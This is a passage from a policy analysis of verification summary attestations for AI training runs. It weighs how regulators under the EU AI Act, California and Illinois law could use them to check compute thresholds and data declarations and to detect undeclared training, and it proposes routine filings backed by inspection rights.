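An early version of SB 813, which the California State Senate describes as a voluntary framework, would have given developers a complete defense against some injury claims if a state-approved organization had certified their model. A later version reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim of harm. A court might treat a VSA similarly, but only if it formed part of such an audit.

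### A claim about training compute

The lab might want to use its VSA to show that checkpoint D is below a legal threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines (republished in PPC Land, 2025). Providers of such models have extra duties.

The peak rate for one B200 is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. This is the "dense" rate, which leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised figure. The most that the cluster could have done in 30 days is therefore:

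128 GPUs × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ operations

That is about 7.5% of the EU threshold, and the true figure would be lower because GPUs do not sustain their peak rate during training. The limit depends on precision, since a B200 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and four times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Even at the 4-bit rate, the run could not have exceeded 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30% of the threshold. The verifier should use this higher figure unless the approved training program fixes the precision.

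The verifier also needs to know how many GPUs took part and for how long. Rule 1 and the GPU identities in the hardware results give the number, provided the approved program rejects weight updates from any other machine. The verifier can establish the length of the run from its own clock, without trusting the lab's timestamps, because the program started after the verifier sent the first nonce and finished before it received the final record.

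None of the six rules limits compute, so `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1` does not include this claim. The verifier could add a second custom value, such as `EXAMPLE_RUN_BELOW_1E25_V1`, with a published definition. The regulator would then learn that the run was under the threshold without learning the size of the cluster.

The claim covers only the run, but the legal threshold is cumulative. The AI Act's recitals count computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Rule 5 excludes earlier training of the same weights, because it required the first segment to start from newly initialized ones. But if a much larger model generated part of the training data, the dataset's digest would not show how much computation that took. The VSA also doesn't cover fine-tuning after the lab saved checkpoint D. The regulator could accept the VSA for the 30-day run, but it would need records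 or a formal declaration from the lab for everything else.

The Act can still apply to a model below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and the Commission can designate such a model as posing that risk. If the lab's GPUs averaged more than about 13% of their 16-bit peak, the run passed the 10²³ mark for general-purpose models. If checkpoint D generates text, the Commission could probably use Article 91 to ask about it.

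### Claims about data and identity

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Rule 4 could help a regulator check that summary. If the Commission obtained the dataset from the lab, it could compute its digests and compare them with those in the policy's private annex. A match would show that the lab had declared these files, and the VSA would show that the verifier found that the lab had used no others.

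The regulator would then have to examine the files itself, or appoint someone to, because a digest does not show whether a file's label is accurate. Even an accurate label would not settle whether the lab used the data lawfully, since that may depend on a license or an author's objection that is not in the file.

The regulator may also want to know whether the lab deployed the checkpoint that the verifier appraised. If the lab only hosts the model, the Commission, unlike an ordinary customer, can request access to the machines that serve the model and compute the digests there. It may also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access where necessary to protect the evaluation.

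This kind of inspection shows the state of the servers at one moment, and the lab could update the model the next morning. A regulator that cares about continuous use would need regular evidence from the servers as well as occasional visits.

### Training that nobody declares

A VSA covers only its subject, so even a perfect appraisal of checkpoint D cannot show that the lab trained no other model. A lab that secretly trained a second, more dangerous model would not request a VSA for it, and SLSA does not try to catch malicious producers.

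A lab could plausibly get enough equipment for a secret run large enough to matter. About 1,700 B200s running at their 16-bit peak could pass 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, as could about 4,300 at a more realistic 40% of peak. The lab might rent these GPUs from a company the verifier had never heard of.

The VSA also leaves most of the declared cluster's time unaccounted for. It covers 92,160 GPU-hours, about 8% of what the cluster's 128 GPUs can provide in a year. Running all year at their 16-bit peak, these GPUs would stay just below the EU threshold, but at the 8-bit rate they would reach it in about 201 days. A regulator with a reliable list of the lab's hardware could therefore calculate an upper limit on secret training, which no number of VSAs could provide.

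Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a fuller system. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold in memory for an inspector to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Monitoring the chip supply would prevent developers from avoiding discovery by amassing untracked chips.

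The records behind a VSA might help with the second part of this system. If an inspector took a snapshot of the weights on one of the lab's GPUs, the segment records could help explain how the lab had produced them. If no declared run explained the weights, the snapshot would be evidence of an undeclared run. The lab's existing hardware evidence includes no such snapshots, and the six rules do not require them.

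*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

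Existing laws provide parts of such a system. Providers must tell the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, and the Commission could use Article 91 to ask for a chip inventory if it needed one to assess compliance. However, it would first have to suspect the right lab, and because the article is addressed to the provider, it would need another way to get records from a chip seller or an outside cloud company.

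Illinois's law protects employees who report violations of it, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an unexplained training job on the cluster might not qualify. Other whistleblower laws might protect the engineer, but a regulator that wants to hear about secret runs should make the protection explicit.

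### The case for accepting summaries

A regulator that accepted VSAs would put fewer of the lab's secrets at risk. Every copy of the training logs could be stolen, and a government agency is an attractive target. If a VSA contains the information the agency needs, the agency does not need to hold the logs.

The lab may also have a legal argument for this approach. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 decision in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required the disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". A lab could argue by analogy that disclosing its full records is not necessary when a VSA would answer the same question. The case did not concern AI, and the argument would fail wherever the VSA did not answer the question, as with undeclared runs.

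VSAs would also save work. An agency's software could check a thousand of them in minutes, compare their policy digests with a list of approved policies, and flag any with a failed result or an old date. The agency's few specialists could then spend their time on unusual cases. With written reports, someone would have to read each one to find out whether it covered what the agency needed to know.

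A lab could send one VSA to regulators in several countries without sending its evidence abroad. The checkpoint's digest would be the same everywhere, but each regulator would have to decide whether the policy suited its own law. Some states have shown interest in avoiding duplicate work. SB 813 requires California's agency to allow, where practicable, the use of reports prepared for similar requirements, and Illinois can designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting and audits for developers to follow instead of its own. Neither law provides for foreign VSAs.

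### The case against

A regulator has a duty to judge for itself whether a company has broken the law. It might reasonably use a VSA to decide which labs to look at first, but it should not clear a lab of a serious accusation only because a private company's software returned `PASSED`. The six rules are technical conditions that their author chose, not legal tests, and a lab could satisfy all six while breaking copyright law.

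A regulator that relied on VSAs for several years could also lose the ability to judge the evidence itself, because it might stop hiring people who can read hardware reports and training code. It would then have to accept the verifier's account of any dispute, including disputes about the verifier's own work.

A related danger is that the developer captures its auditor. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the auditor may still want to be rehired. The Commission appoints its own experts and must consider any contracts they had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission's approach is a better model for a VSA that a regulator intends to rely on heavily.

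To contest a `FAILED` VSA, a lab would also need to know which rule it had broken and on what evidence, but the standard VSA fields do not include reasons. Under the EU's detailed rules, the Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. On request, it must also provide the documents mentioned in those findings, with secrets redacted. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under strict conditions. A `FAILED` verdict without reasons would fit poorly into this procedure.

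An outsider, such as an author who suspects that the lab copied her books, cannot challenge a `PASSED` VSA without seeing the evidence, which the lab will not show her. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, discuss a possible answer from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. A regulator could do the same with training evidence, but only if it could obtain it.

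### Routine summaries with a right to inspect

A regulator does not have to choose between trusting every VSA and collecting every log. It could accept VSAs as routine filings and keep the right to inspect the evidence that each one commits to. No current law sets up this arrangement, but it might work as follows:

1. The lab files a VSA for each model that the rules cover, together with a short report on the appraisal's limitations. The VSA has to include a policy digest and an entry in `inputAttestations`. The lab also declares any training, fine-tuning or synthetic data that the VSA leaves out.

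2. The regulator's software performs the seven mandatory checks and compares the policy with an approved version. The regulator records its acceptance for one specific claim, such as "this run was below 10²⁵ operations", and for nothing more.

3. The regulator inspects some models at random and others because of a complaint, a whistleblower's report or newly discovered flaws in the hardware. The lab cannot know in advance which models these will be.

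4. For an inspection, the lab or the verifier produces the records, and the regulator checks them against the digests in the VSA. Its own experts then repeat the appraisal. They can do this at the lab's premises if the records are too sensitive to move.

5. If the records are missing or do not match, the regulator stops relying on the VSA. The lab can see the reasons and respond before any penalty.

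In the two-stage design described earlier, the VSA lists only one appraisal record, so the inspector has to obtain that record first and use the 129 digests inside it to check the rest of the evidence. The right to inspect should explicitly cover all of this evidence, or the lab could hand over only the appraisal record and claim to have complied.

The records also have to be kept for as long as a regulator might need them. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and investigative steps can extend this to ten years or sometimes longer. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the basis of their results for at least ten years. Illinois developers must keep the unredacted audit report, though not necessarily the evidence behind it, for as long as they deploy the model and five years after that. It would be sensible to keep training evidence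 for ten years or the Illinois period, whichever is longer, with an extension during any open investigation.

The Commission could probably try this without a new law, because Article 91 already lets it request information needed to assess compliance. It would still have to publish guidance on which claims it would accept and for what purpose. Random inspections might need a firmer legal basis, since each request has to state its purpose and ask for necessary information. Illinois would need to give its officials an explicit right to see the unredacted evidence, or at least the right to send their own auditor. California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but AB 1405 doesn't give it the power to demand records from the lab.
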